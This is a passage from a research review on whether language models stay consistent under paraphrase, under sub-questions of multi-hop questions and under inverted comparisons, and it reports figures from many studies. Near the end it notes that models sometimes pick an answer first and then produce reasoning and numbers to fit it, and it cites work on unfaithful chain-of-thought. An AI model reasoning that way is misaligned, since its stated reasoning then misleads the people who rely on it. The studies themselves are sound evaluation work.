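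Part of the loss may also come from scoring. Kostić and colleagues used a third measure, which gives credit for answers similar in meaning to the correct one. By that measure, synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score by only 1.6 points, so some of its new answers were probably right but worded differently. When the researchers had Llama substitute synonyms, they told it to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged. They describe no such safeguard for rearranged sentences, where changing the word order could split the answer.

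*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* is more informative about the question alone. This 2025 paper studies systems that fetch passages with a search program before they answer. A Llama model wrote the paraphrases, in one condition with the correct answer in view and in the other without it:

| Questions | EM |
|---|---|
| Original | 37.0 |
| Paraphrases written with the answer in view | 36.4 |
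| Paraphrases written without it | 27.4 |

When the writer couldn't see the answer, it sometimes changed what the question asked. For example, it turned "What nationality was Person X?" into a question about the person's ethnic background, so "American" was no longer the obvious answer. Showing it the answer prevented this, and the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The writer may also have chosen more helpful wordings when it could see the answer, although the researchers found no case of the answer itself leaking into a paraphrase. Even so, an unchecked automatic paraphrase can lower a system's accuracy by more than ten times as much as a careful one.

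### Newer models without a passage

Most recent paraphrase tests give the model no passage to read. A failure may therefore mean that the model did not recall a fact under the new wording, which is a different problem from misreading a text.

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two language models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 599 multiple-choice school science questions from the ARC dataset. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10, with the largest drop for Mistral on the easier questions, from 0.84 to 0.74.

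The checks on these paraphrases were weak. A program checked that the new question was not empty, differed from the original and was not much shorter, but it did not compare their meanings. Checking by hand, Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases had added or left out information. When a paraphrase failed the program's checks three times, the program used the original question instead, which would make the measured drop smaller. The figures of 0.06 to 0.10 therefore reflect mistakes by both the answering model and the rewording model.

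Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, worked on a much larger scale, with 34 models, six multiple-choice benchmarks and five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 28 of the models did worse on reworded questions and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed. One of the benchmarks, RACE, is a reading-comprehension test, but the prompt that the researchers print has room only for the question and the options. (The reworded benchmark questions in *RoParQ* (2025), which also tests a form of reasoning-based training, come from sets that normally have no passage either.)

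On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15 to 30% of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues call a model consistent when it repeats the same answer, even a wrong one. By that standard, some of the weakest models were very consistent, because they picked the same option whatever the wording.

The share of questions that got the same answer across all wordings fell with each paraphrase the researchers added. Some decline is close to guaranteed, because adding a wording can never reduce the number of different answers. The researchers take the decline as a sign that paraphrasing confuses the models and that their paraphrases are sound. They also point out that the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy, 0.54, but five equally faulty paraphrases would also produce that result.

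### Average drop and worst-of-*k* failure

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. You reword each question once, and eight of the 80 correct answers become wrong while six of the 20 wrong answers become right. The score falls two points, to 78, although 14 answers changed between right and wrong.

If each of the 80 questions is reworded five times, and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of failing, about 33 questions will fail at least once. If the same eight questions fail every time, the number stays at eight, although the average drop is the same.

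In general, if one rewording fails with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* rewordings fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. It grows quickly even when *p* is small:

| One rewording | At least one of 5 | At least one of 10 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

Real failures cluster on certain questions, so the true figure is usually lower. But it can't fall as *k* grows.

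Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report both quantities for 13 models, without passages. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, which then had to pass a check by the same model and an entailment test in both directions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. The results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, are typical of the stronger models:

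| Dataset | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |

The last column shows consistency in the strict sense. On GSM8K the average drop is 4.3 points, but GPT-4.1 got about a quarter of the questions it first answered correctly wrong under at least one wording. Switching on written reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' strict scores on GSM8K, but these scores were still well below the models' ordinary accuracy.

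A model's average score can stay the same even when rewording changes the verdicts on many questions. The small Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings. Yet for 23.1% of the questions, the majority verdict (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the verdict on the original.

The average is the better measure of how a model will do on ordinary users' questions, since each user normally asks in only one way. The worst of *k* matters more when someone can keep rephrasing until the model fails, or when a single wrong answer has serious consequences.

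### A generator trained to make models fail

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a language model to rephrase closed-book questions in that way. The model, based on Qwen2.5-3B, learns by reinforcement. It writes a group of paraphrases, each receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely.

Training has two stages. In the first, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether the paraphrase means the same as the original. The paraphrase scores zero if the meaning has changed. Otherwise it gets one point, plus up to one more for being different from the others in its group, which stops the generator from copying the question.

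In the second stage, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which has already answered the original question correctly, answers the paraphrase. A wrong answer adds two points and a partly right one adds one. A correct answer sets the whole score to zero, even if the paraphrase had earned points for meaning and variety. A faithful paraphrase that makes the model fail can earn up to four points.

Yu and colleagues then counted failures on TruthfulQA, using only questions that the answering model had answered correctly in their original wording. They counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original question. The untrained generator in the table is plain Qwen2.5-3B, given the same instructions as the trained one.

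| Answering model | Questions first answered correctly | Untrained generator: failures with 1 paraphrase | With 5 | Trained generator: failures with 1 paraphrase | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 246 | 81 | 183 | 118 | 214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 247 | 84 | 182 | 136 | 215 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 323 | 98 | 233 | 147 | 277 |

Training helps the generator, but extra attempts help it more. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the untrained generator caused 183 failures with five tries, while the trained one caused 118 with one try. A larger model can also do better without the training. With a single paraphrase, untrained DeepSeek-V3 made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 164 questions, compared with 147 for the trained generator.

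GPT-5, released in 2025, was much steadier. It failed on 6.2% of its 645 questions with one paraphrase and on 14.6% with five. If failures at the one-paraphrase rate had been independent, it would have failed on about 27% with five, so its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Qwen2.5-3B failed on 87% with five paraphrases, compared with the 96% expected if its failures had been independent.

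Yu and colleagues started from correct answers, so these percentages count only answers that went from right to wrong, whereas a drop in accuracy would also take into account answers that went from wrong to right. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, which got only 31% of TruthfulQA right. A lucky answer can become wrong under any new wording, even one that is no harder than the original.

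### Are the reworded questions harder or ambiguous?

The instructions to the generator in *Hallucination-R1* suggest double negatives, nested clauses, unusual word order and archaic language as ways to make a question more challenging without changing its meaning. A person might also struggle with such a question.

Yu and colleagues tested whether length or syntax could explain why Qwen2.5-3B failed on some paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They measured how many words each paraphrase added and how much deeper its grammar became, based on the longest chain of grammatical links from the main word of the sentence. On both measures, the paraphrases that made the model fail overlapped heavily with those that didn't. In a closer analysis, they found that the paraphrases that caused failures were slightly longer and more complex on average, a tendency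 they describe as small but systematic.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model fails whenever a question gets long. Added difficulty could still be a cause, though. Both groups came from the same generator, which tends to lengthen questions, and if all its paraphrases were harder than the originals, the two groups could still look alike. Word counts and grammatical depth also don't measure ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "Greek", but a paraphrase led the model to answer "film". This is the wrong kind of answer, so the model had probably misidentified what the question required.

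DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases as equivalent, while people who examined 500 of them accepted 83%. If that sample is typical, at least four or five paraphrases in every hundred passed the judge without being equivalent. For Qwen2.5-3B that would be about 11 of 246, too few to explain its 118 failures. For GPT-5 it would be about 29 of 645, compared with 40 failures. With five paraphrases per question, about a fifth of the questions would have at least one faulty version, which is more than GPT-5's failure rate of 14.6%. Not every faulty paraphrase produces a wrong answer, but the generator was rewarded for paraphrases that passed this judge and made a model fail, so the judge's mistakes are likely to be among the failures. The small models' instability is real, but GPT-5's failures may be due more to faulty paraphrases than to the model.

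The same problem affects the strict scores from Faghih and colleagues. On GSM8K, people agreed with the automatic equivalence check on 92.4% of the pairs they examined. If the other 7.6% were faulty and the faults were independent, about half the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase, which could account for GPT-4.1's whole fall from 94.0 to 70.0. On TruthfulQA, agreement was 98%. Assuming eight paraphrases per question, roughly the GSM8K number, about 15% of the questions would be affected, too few to explain the whole fall from 76.3 to 58.5. Some of that fall is probably real, but language models also graded the answers, and their errors also add up across wordings.

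Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase. They conclude that their findings hold, and for the weaker models they do. The share of questions on which the original and majority verdicts differed fell only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B, but from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bad paraphrases therefore account for a larger part of the apparent instability in better models.

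None of these paraphrase studies reports having people answer the reworded questions, which would test difficulty more directly. Gardner and colleagues did this with their contrast sets. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, and at least one rewrite replaced a technical term. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the synonym version changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 for rearranged sentences, and some of that difference must come from replacing technical terms.

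## Asking for one step of a multi-step question

Asking for each step of a question separately reveals more about how a model reached its answer than a paraphrase does, because a paraphrase keeps the whole question. If a model correctly gives Port Ellery as the birthplace of the director of *The Glass Harbour* but can't name the director, it may have found the birthplace without identifying the director.

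### Splitting 1,000 HotpotQA questions

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, ran this test on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A program drafted two sub-questions for each, and people corrected the drafts.

The program's splitting method came from DecompRC, a reading model that breaks multi-hop questions into simpler ones. A neural network trained on 400 annotated questions predicted where to split each question, and hand-written rules turned the pieces into two questions, the second with a blank for the answer to the first.

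To fill the blank, the program used the titles of the two paragraphs behind each HotpotQA question. Usually at least one paragraph mentioned the other's title, and that title is probably the answer to the first step. In the invented passage, suppose sentence 1 comes from an article called "The Glass Harbour" and sentence 3 from one called "Marta Lindqvist". Sentence 1 mentions Lindqvist but sentence 3 doesn't mention the film, so the program would pick "Marta Lindqvist". If each paragraph mentioned the other's title, the program picked the title that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. If neither paragraph mentioned the other's title, perhaps because the text used another name, it picked the title that shared more words with the other paragraph. The second sub-question had the same answer as the original question.

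Annotators then checked each example against the two paragraphs. They threw out questions that didn't need several steps or whose HotpotQA answer was wrong, and corrected faulty sub-questions and intermediate answers.

### The right year and the wrong film

One of the original questions asks when Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the answer is 1999, which the tested model got right. But when the researchers asked only which film has Schwarzenegger in that role, the model answered *True Lies*, another of his films, described in one of the distractor paragraphs. When they named *End of Days* and asked for the year of the promo, it answered 1999 again.

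Tang and colleagues suggest that the model found the year by matching the band's name, because the paragraph about the band's song contains "1999". The paragraph about the film also contains "1999", so the example doesn't show which paragraph the model used. Either way, the model could give the right year without being able to name the film.

The researchers tested three of the best HotpotQA models of the time: DecompRC itself, DFGN and CogQA. The last two both link names in the text into a network. The table covers the full questions each model got right by EM, as percentages of all 1,000 questions.

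| First step | Second step | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| All correct full answers | | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| **Failure rate** | | **60.4%** | **50.4%** | **49.8%** |

The failure rate is the share of correct full answers for which the model failed at least one sub-question. For DFGN, the three failure rows add up to 35.1 of the 58.1 points for correct full answers, a failure rate of 60.4%.

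Because EM counts harmless differences in wording as errors, Tang and colleagues also used a looser score, partial match. An answer passes if its F1 is above 0.8, or if its F1 is above 0.6 and either the answer or the key contains the other. "Port Ellery, Canada" would pass by the second rule. With this score, the failure rates fall to 48.9% for DFGN, 38.4% for DecompRC and 38.9% for CogQA.

The number of failures hardly changes, though, at 34.8 points for DFGN under partial match and 35.1 under EM. The share of correct answers with a failed step falls mainly because partial match accepts more of the full answers, 71.1% instead of 58.1%. Strict string matching therefore explains some of the failure rate under EM, but even under partial match DFGN failed a step for almost half of the questions it answered correctly.

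### Skipped steps or unfamiliar questions

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models matched words near the answer instead of following the steps. In the failures they examined, the second sub-question often closely resembled the text around the answer. The table fits this explanation, since the most common failure is a wrong first step with a right second one, as you would expect from a model that used only the second half of the question. Min and colleagues had already shown with their single-paragraph model that many HotpotQA questions can be answered that way.

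Short questions may also have been unfamiliar to the models, which were trained on long ones. This would explain why a model sometimes got the full question and the first step right but the second step wrong. The second sub-question ought to be easier than the full question because it already names the linking film or person, so skipping the first step can't explain why a model would fail it. Under partial match, these cases make up 11.9 points for DFGN, about a third of its failures.

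But unfamiliarity with sub-questions doesn't fully explain the failures. CogQA had slightly higher F1 scores on the sub-questions (69.65 and 68.49) than on the full questions (67.82). DecompRC works by splitting questions, so sub-questions should be familiar to it, but it still got a sub-question wrong in half of the cases where its final answer was correct. The HotpotQA model that Geva and colleagues tested did well on pruned questions, although it received only the relevant text, without distracting paragraphs such as the one about *True Lies*.

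Both explanations are probably partly right. The first-step failures look more like the result of shortcuts, and the second-step failures look more like trouble with the new form of question.

When a model answers the full question correctly but fails a sub-question, this shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can carry out each step when asked. The failure doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because the full question can contain a clue that the sub-question lacks. In the film example, "Guns N' Roses" points to the paragraph about the song, which names *End of Days*, but the first sub-question doesn't mention the band. Passing both sub-questions doesn't prove much about how the model answered the full question either, because a model can know who directed a film and still find the director's birthplace by matching words.

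### Training on short questions first

If the main problem were that models are unfamiliar with short questions, practice with them should help. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built a model, PCL, around this idea in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*. They suspected that models lose the ability to answer single-step questions while learning to answer multi-hop ones.

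To build PCL, researchers first trained ELECTRA, a language model from Google, on the single-step questions in SQuAD. They then froze the part that encodes the text, so that further training couldn't overwrite it, and trained additional parts on HotpotQA. A separate classifier labeled each question as a bridge or comparison question. PCL then put a matching "soft prompt", a short series of learned numbers, before the input to steer the model toward the right kind of reasoning. It also chose paragraphs one at a time, using each to help find the next.

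On the 1,000 examples from Tang and colleagues, PCL scored 73.8 EM on the full questions, 68.4 on the first sub-questions and 68.5 on the second. Deng and colleagues report that its score dropped by only 2.4 points on average, but the average drop in their results is 5.35 EM, or 4.8 F1. HGN, an earlier model they used for comparison, dropped slightly less, by 4.6 EM and 4.3 F1. PCL outscored HGN on all three kinds of question, but its lead was no larger on the sub-questions than on the full questions.

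PCL's failure rate was 40.9%, compared with about 42% for HGN and 60.4% for DFGN. HGN improved on DFGN nearly as much as PCL did, without PCL's training method, so stronger language models may account for most of the improvement.

Most of the remaining failures are on the first step. PCL answered the full question correctly 96% of the time when it got both steps right and 95% of the time when it got only the second right, so its answer to the first sub-question barely helps predict whether it would get the full question right. Practice with short questions didn't remove these failures, which makes the shortcut explanation more likely, and Deng and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are hard to avoid. But they didn't test PCL without the SQuAD training on the sub-questions, so the effect of that training alone is unknown.

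### Sub-question tests of language models

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the facts in 300 Wikipedia passages to make it harder for language models to answer from memory. GPT-4 replaced names and other key phrases, and the researchers translated the results into Chinese and back to alter the wording. GPT-4 then wrote multi-hop questions and sub-questions about the new passages, and people checked the questions.

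When GPT-3.5 answered a two-step question correctly, it got at least one of the steps wrong 57.1% of the time. The figure was 18.1% for GPT-4 and 16.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. These percentages follow from the paper's exact-match (EM) results for each combination of right and wrong answers.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, reused the HotpotQA sub-questions to test Gemma 3, Google's 27-billion-parameter open model. They supplied only the two relevant passages and removed any question that the tested models could answer with a passage missing. When Gemma answered the full question correctly in English, it got a step wrong only 12% of the time. This is what you would expect if shortcuts had caused many of the earlier failures, but Gemma was also much stronger than the earlier models and had no distractors.

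The language of the question and passages also matters. When the question was in Chinese and at least one passage was in another language, Gemma got only the first step wrong in 33% of the multi-step questions it answered correctly.

Meng and colleagues also measured how much each passage contributed to the correct answer, by deleting words and recording how far the answer's probability fell. Even when Gemma had failed the first sub-question, the first passage accounted for at least a third of the total effect. It often mattered more than when Gemma had answered both sub-questions correctly. Some effect was inevitable because the researchers had kept only questions that required both passages, but a model can evidently use a passage to answer the full question and still fail a direct question about it.

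*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) looks for skipped steps more directly, by removing the first passage. On two-step questions, accuracy generally fell if the model didn't already know the missing fact. On four-step questions, fine-tuned models could even become more accurate, so they probably weren't following every step.

Sometimes a model's answer to a single step is counted as a failure even though it is better than the model's answer to the full question. In an example from *CRiT-QA*, a model correctly answers "Hancock County" when asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in, but answers "Unanswerable" when asked where he was born. The only paragraph printed with the example says that Greenfield is in Hancock County, and the printed part doesn't mention Dismore. If the model saw only this text, "Unanswerable" was right and the correct county was a guess.

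*CRiT-QA* scores only final answers. With the original facts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 on exact match. Changing the facts lowered this to 50.9, and adding paragraphs that supported false chains of reasoning lowered it further, to 47.7 in one of the paper's tables and 44.3 in another. We can tell from these scores that the altered text was harder, but not which step went wrong.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, scored models on each step of questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four steps. They gave the models the paragraphs and the correct sub-questions, and asked them to answer each sub-question, identify the supporting paragraphs and say which steps depended on which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average F1 of the step answers was 0.697 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.468 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

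GPT-5's low answer score is probably due as much to how it words its answers as to its reasoning. It scored 0.853 for identifying the supporting paragraphs, well above the small Qwen3-8B's 0.706, but Qwen3-8B scored higher on the answers, with 0.504. A model that finds the right paragraph but answers in a full sentence loses much of its F1.

### Failing a step and failing to combine steps

A model can also answer every step correctly and still get the full question wrong. This is called the compositionality gap, a term that *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces to work by Press and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Studies calculate the gap in different ways. Here it means the share of full questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers every step correctly.

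The same results therefore give two rates. The failure rate is how often a model gets a step wrong when its full answer is correct, and the compositionality gap is how often its full answer is wrong when it gets the steps right. The figures below all use EM.

| Model | Test | Failure rate | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | HotpotQA | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| DecompRC | HotpotQA | 50.4% | 8.7% |
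| CogQA | HotpotQA | 49.8% | 11.9% |
| PCL | HotpotQA | 40.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | CofCA, two steps | 57.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4 | CofCA, two steps | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| o1-preview | CofCA, two steps | 16.5% | 17.8% |

The fine-tuned models often answered the full question correctly while getting a step wrong, but they seldom got the steps right and the full question wrong. They had trained on full HotpotQA questions, and the last sub-question has the same answer as the full one, so a model that got the last step right had usually answered the full question correctly too. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern and had more trouble combining steps than its failure rate would suggest. The two datasets differ too much for a close comparison. The last three rows are approximate because Wu and colleagues elsewhere report full-question scores 5 to 10 points higher for the three language models.

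Meng and colleagues instead calculate the share of wrong answers for which the model got both steps right. For Gemma, on English questions with English passages, this was 14%. They then asked Gemma the sub-questions one at a time and let it see its own answers when giving the final answer. On the questions where it had failed to combine the steps, this raised the average F1 across languages from 7.2 to 39.8. For a bridge question, the model only had to repeat its answer to the last step, so a score of about 40 is surprisingly low. Some of these cases may be mismatches of wording or language that have little to do with reasoning.

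The gap can be much wider without a passage, when the model has to recall the facts as well as combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that, in a controlled experiment with biographies, a model with 97% accuracy on single facts scored close to zero on two-step questions when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. One explanation, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws from earlier studies of models' internal workings, is that a model may identify the person or thing that links the two facts but fail to use it later in its processing.

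Writing out the steps helps a good deal. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 967 four-step multiple-choice questions, again without a passage. Each question combines facts with some arithmetic. To answer one, the model must identify the home country of the author of *Candida* (Ireland), calculate how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates (35), and find the party founded in that country 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

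When the models had answered all four steps correctly, they got the full question right only about 60% of the time if they answered directly. Chain of thought raised this by 21.9 points, to about 82%. It made almost no difference when the models had got three of the steps wrong. Written reasoning helps a model use the facts it has but doesn't supply missing ones. Some of the correct steps must have been lucky guesses, since each had only four options.

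*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) guarded against lucky guesses by requiring a model to give the right answer under several wordings of each fact. The study tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates. On two-step questions that passed this check, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes in 17 cases, while DeepHermes-3, a model trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 47% of 19 cases. The two models were about equally accurate on the individual facts, so the difference probably lies in how the models combined the facts, though the samples are tiny. Letting the models write out their reasoning reduced failures by a factor of three to five.

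The researchers also put invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers directly into the prompt, which makes the task closer to reading comprehension. Qwen2.5-7B answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases. It got the full question wrong in 28 of those 36, or 78%, according to the paper's results for each type of question (the paper's overall figure is 89%). For a model of this size, putting the facts in the prompt was not enough to ensure that it could answer the full question when it could answer the sub-questions.

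## Asking the opposite question

Unlike a sub-question, which drops part of the original question, an inverted question keeps all of it and needs exactly the same facts. A model that has both release dates can answer "Which film came out first?" and "Which film came out later?" equally well, because the second answer is the other film. If it gets only one of the two right, it probably didn't compare the dates. Inverted questions are also easy to make, because a simple rule can generate and label them.

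### The arithmetic of inverted pairs

A model that ignores the words "first" and "later" and gives the same name both times gets exactly one question of every pair right, because each name is the correct answer to one of the two questions. If it scores 80% on the originals, it must score 20% on the inversions, and its consistency is zero because it never gets both right. Its average is 50%, the same as random guessing between the two names, but random guessing would get both questions right in a quarter of the pairs. Consistency far below 25% therefore suggests that a model is repeating the same name rather than guessing at random.

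Most models do something in between. When a model gives the same name twice, it gets one answer right. When it gives different names, it gets both right or both wrong. If *C* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *W* the share with both wrong, then

accuracy on originals + accuracy on inversions = 1 + *C* − *W*.

If a model scores 80% on the original questions and 60% on the inversions, the share of pairs where it gets both right (*C*) minus the share where it gets both wrong (*W*) is 40 percentage points. It might get both right in 40% of pairs and never get both wrong, giving the same answer to both questions in the other 60%. Or it might get both right in 60% and both wrong in 20%, and repeat its answer in only 20%. Both cases produce the same averages, so researchers need to report results for each pair.

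RoBERTa, fine-tuned on HotpotQA, contradicted itself on 65.2% of inverted comparison questions before researchers added such questions to its training data. *Lost with a Map* (2026) has a similar result from a test that changes the preceding conversation but not the question. Qwen-7B-IT picked the correct value 43.4% of the time but got both halves of a pair right only 2.7% of the time, compared with about 19% if its errors had been independent.

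Changing the comparison word is different from swapping the order of the candidates. The table shows two strategies that ignore the comparison word.

| Question | Correct answer | Model that always names *The Glass Harbour* | Model that always names the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came out first, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*? | *The Glass Harbour* | Right | Right |
| Which came out later, *The Glass Harbour* or *Night Ferry*? | *Night Ferry* | Wrong | Wrong |
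| Which came out first, *Night Ferry* or *The Glass Harbour*? | *The Glass Harbour* | Right | Wrong |
| Which came out later, *Night Ferry* or *The Glass Harbour*? | *Night Ferry* | Wrong | Right |

The two models look identical until someone swaps the candidates. Swapping them doesn't change the correct answer to these questions, but it does change the answer to a yes/no question. For example, the answer to "Did *The Glass Harbour* come out before *Night Ferry*?" is yes, but it becomes no when the titles are swapped.

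### Models that contradict their own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, varied both the comparison word and the order of the candidates. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten attributes, including the length of rivers, the population of cities and the hotness of chili peppers. The models had to answer from memory, without a passage. Each pair appeared in twelve prompts, with three wordings that asked for the higher value, three that asked for the lower, and both candidate orders for each wording.

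The researchers also asked each model for the values themselves, in three wordings, and kept the number in which the model was most confident. They could then check whether its choices agreed with its own numbers. (They call this agreement "internal consistency", which is different from consistency across variants.)

The models' answers often contradicted each other. Comparing the two numbers a model gave would have produced the right answer much more often than asking it to choose. The smallest models chose correctly barely more often than chance. Larger models did better, though not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but chose correctly less often.

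Part of this gap may come from the scoring. When a reply contained several numbers, the program kept the one closest to the correct answer, which made the models' numerical knowledge look a little better than it was.

Accuracy tended to drop when the question asked for the lower value instead of the higher one. The drop shrank with model size and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. A small drop doesn't prove that a model uses the comparison word. Since every pair appeared in both orders, a model that always named the first candidate would score 50% on both kinds of question and show no drop. Only an average above 50% across both kinds shows that the model sometimes uses the word.

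### Order, popularity and word association

If the models weren't using their numbers, something else must have guided their choices. Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues: the order in which the question names the candidates, each candidate's popularity (measured by page views), and how strongly its name is associated with words such as "longest" or "shortest". The association cue favors the Mystic River (113 km) over the Bega River (256 km).

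Such cues are often right. The more popular of two countries also had more people in 68% of the pairs. Chemical elements are an exception, as the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of the pairs. To separate the effect of the cues from that of knowledge, the researchers selected a subset of pairs in which each cue agreed with the facts exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly.

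The researchers measured the effect of a cue with a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the cue agrees with the facts divided by its accuracy when it doesn't. If a model is right 60% of the time when the more popular river is also the longer one, and 50% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. For order, they compared accuracy when the larger candidate was named first with accuracy when it was named second, and divided the higher by the lower.

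| What agrees with the facts | Risk ratio | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B | Strongest of the three cues at every size |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | Present at every size |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 | Present at every size |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 for the largest models | Grows with size |

For most small and mid-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model had the right numbers. The ratios are better for comparing cues within one model than for comparing models, because they depend on the starting accuracy. A ten-point gain gives a ratio of 1.2 if accuracy starts at 50%, but 1.125 if it starts at 80%.

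A simple statistical model given only the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did, but for the larger models, the numbers were the better predictor. The researchers also took questions on which the cues and the numbers pointed to the same candidate, swapped the names and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switched to the other candidate, so the order of the names had decided those answers.

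The larger models followed their own numbers mainly when the two numbers were far apart. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between knowledge and shortcuts. But a model would produce much the same results if it always compared rough magnitudes and the cues determined its answer only when the numbers were close.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related bias in multiple-choice exam questions, where a model's accuracy depends on the correct answer's label. The bias was much weaker in the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it for almost all models.

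### What written reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their test with three Qwen3 models and let them write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. The three cues had almost no effect on the two larger models, but order remained decisive for Qwen3-1.7B.

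Agreement was still below 100%, which is surprising for a task that only requires recalling and comparing two numbers. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. In many cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning, relied on a rule of thumb or ran out of tokens before answering.

The numbers in the reasoning also often differed from those the model gave when asked directly. For example, Qwen3-32B first gave heights of 2,160 meters for Mount Davis and 1,686 for the Grand Colombier. When asked which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 meters and chose Mount Davis. This is correct (the real heights are 979 and 1,534 meters), but it counts as a disagreement because the model's earlier numbers made the Grand Colombier lower. Some of the remaining disagreement therefore comes from unstable recall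 rather than from faulty comparison.

### The same answer to opposite yes/no questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to yes/no comparisons. They built 4,834 pairs of questions, choosing fairly obscure people, places and works. One pair consists of "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the cities swapped. The correct answer is no to the first and yes to the second. Fifteen leading models of the time had to think step by step, again without a passage, and answered each question ten times.

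A pair counted as contradictory only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. On all questions of that type, such as those asking which book is shorter, the model leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that leaning.

Suppose a model answers yes nine times out of ten when yes is correct, and eight times out of ten to the reversed question, when no is correct. Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 20% on the second, so the pair counts if the model leans toward yes on such questions. If it had answered yes to the reversed question only four times out of ten, the accuracies would differ by 30 points and the pair would not count, although single answers to the two questions would still often contradict each other. The published rates therefore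 include stable contradictions but leave out many occasional ones.

The "extended reasoning" models in the table wrote a long chain of thought before replying. The others wrote only the short step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | n/a |
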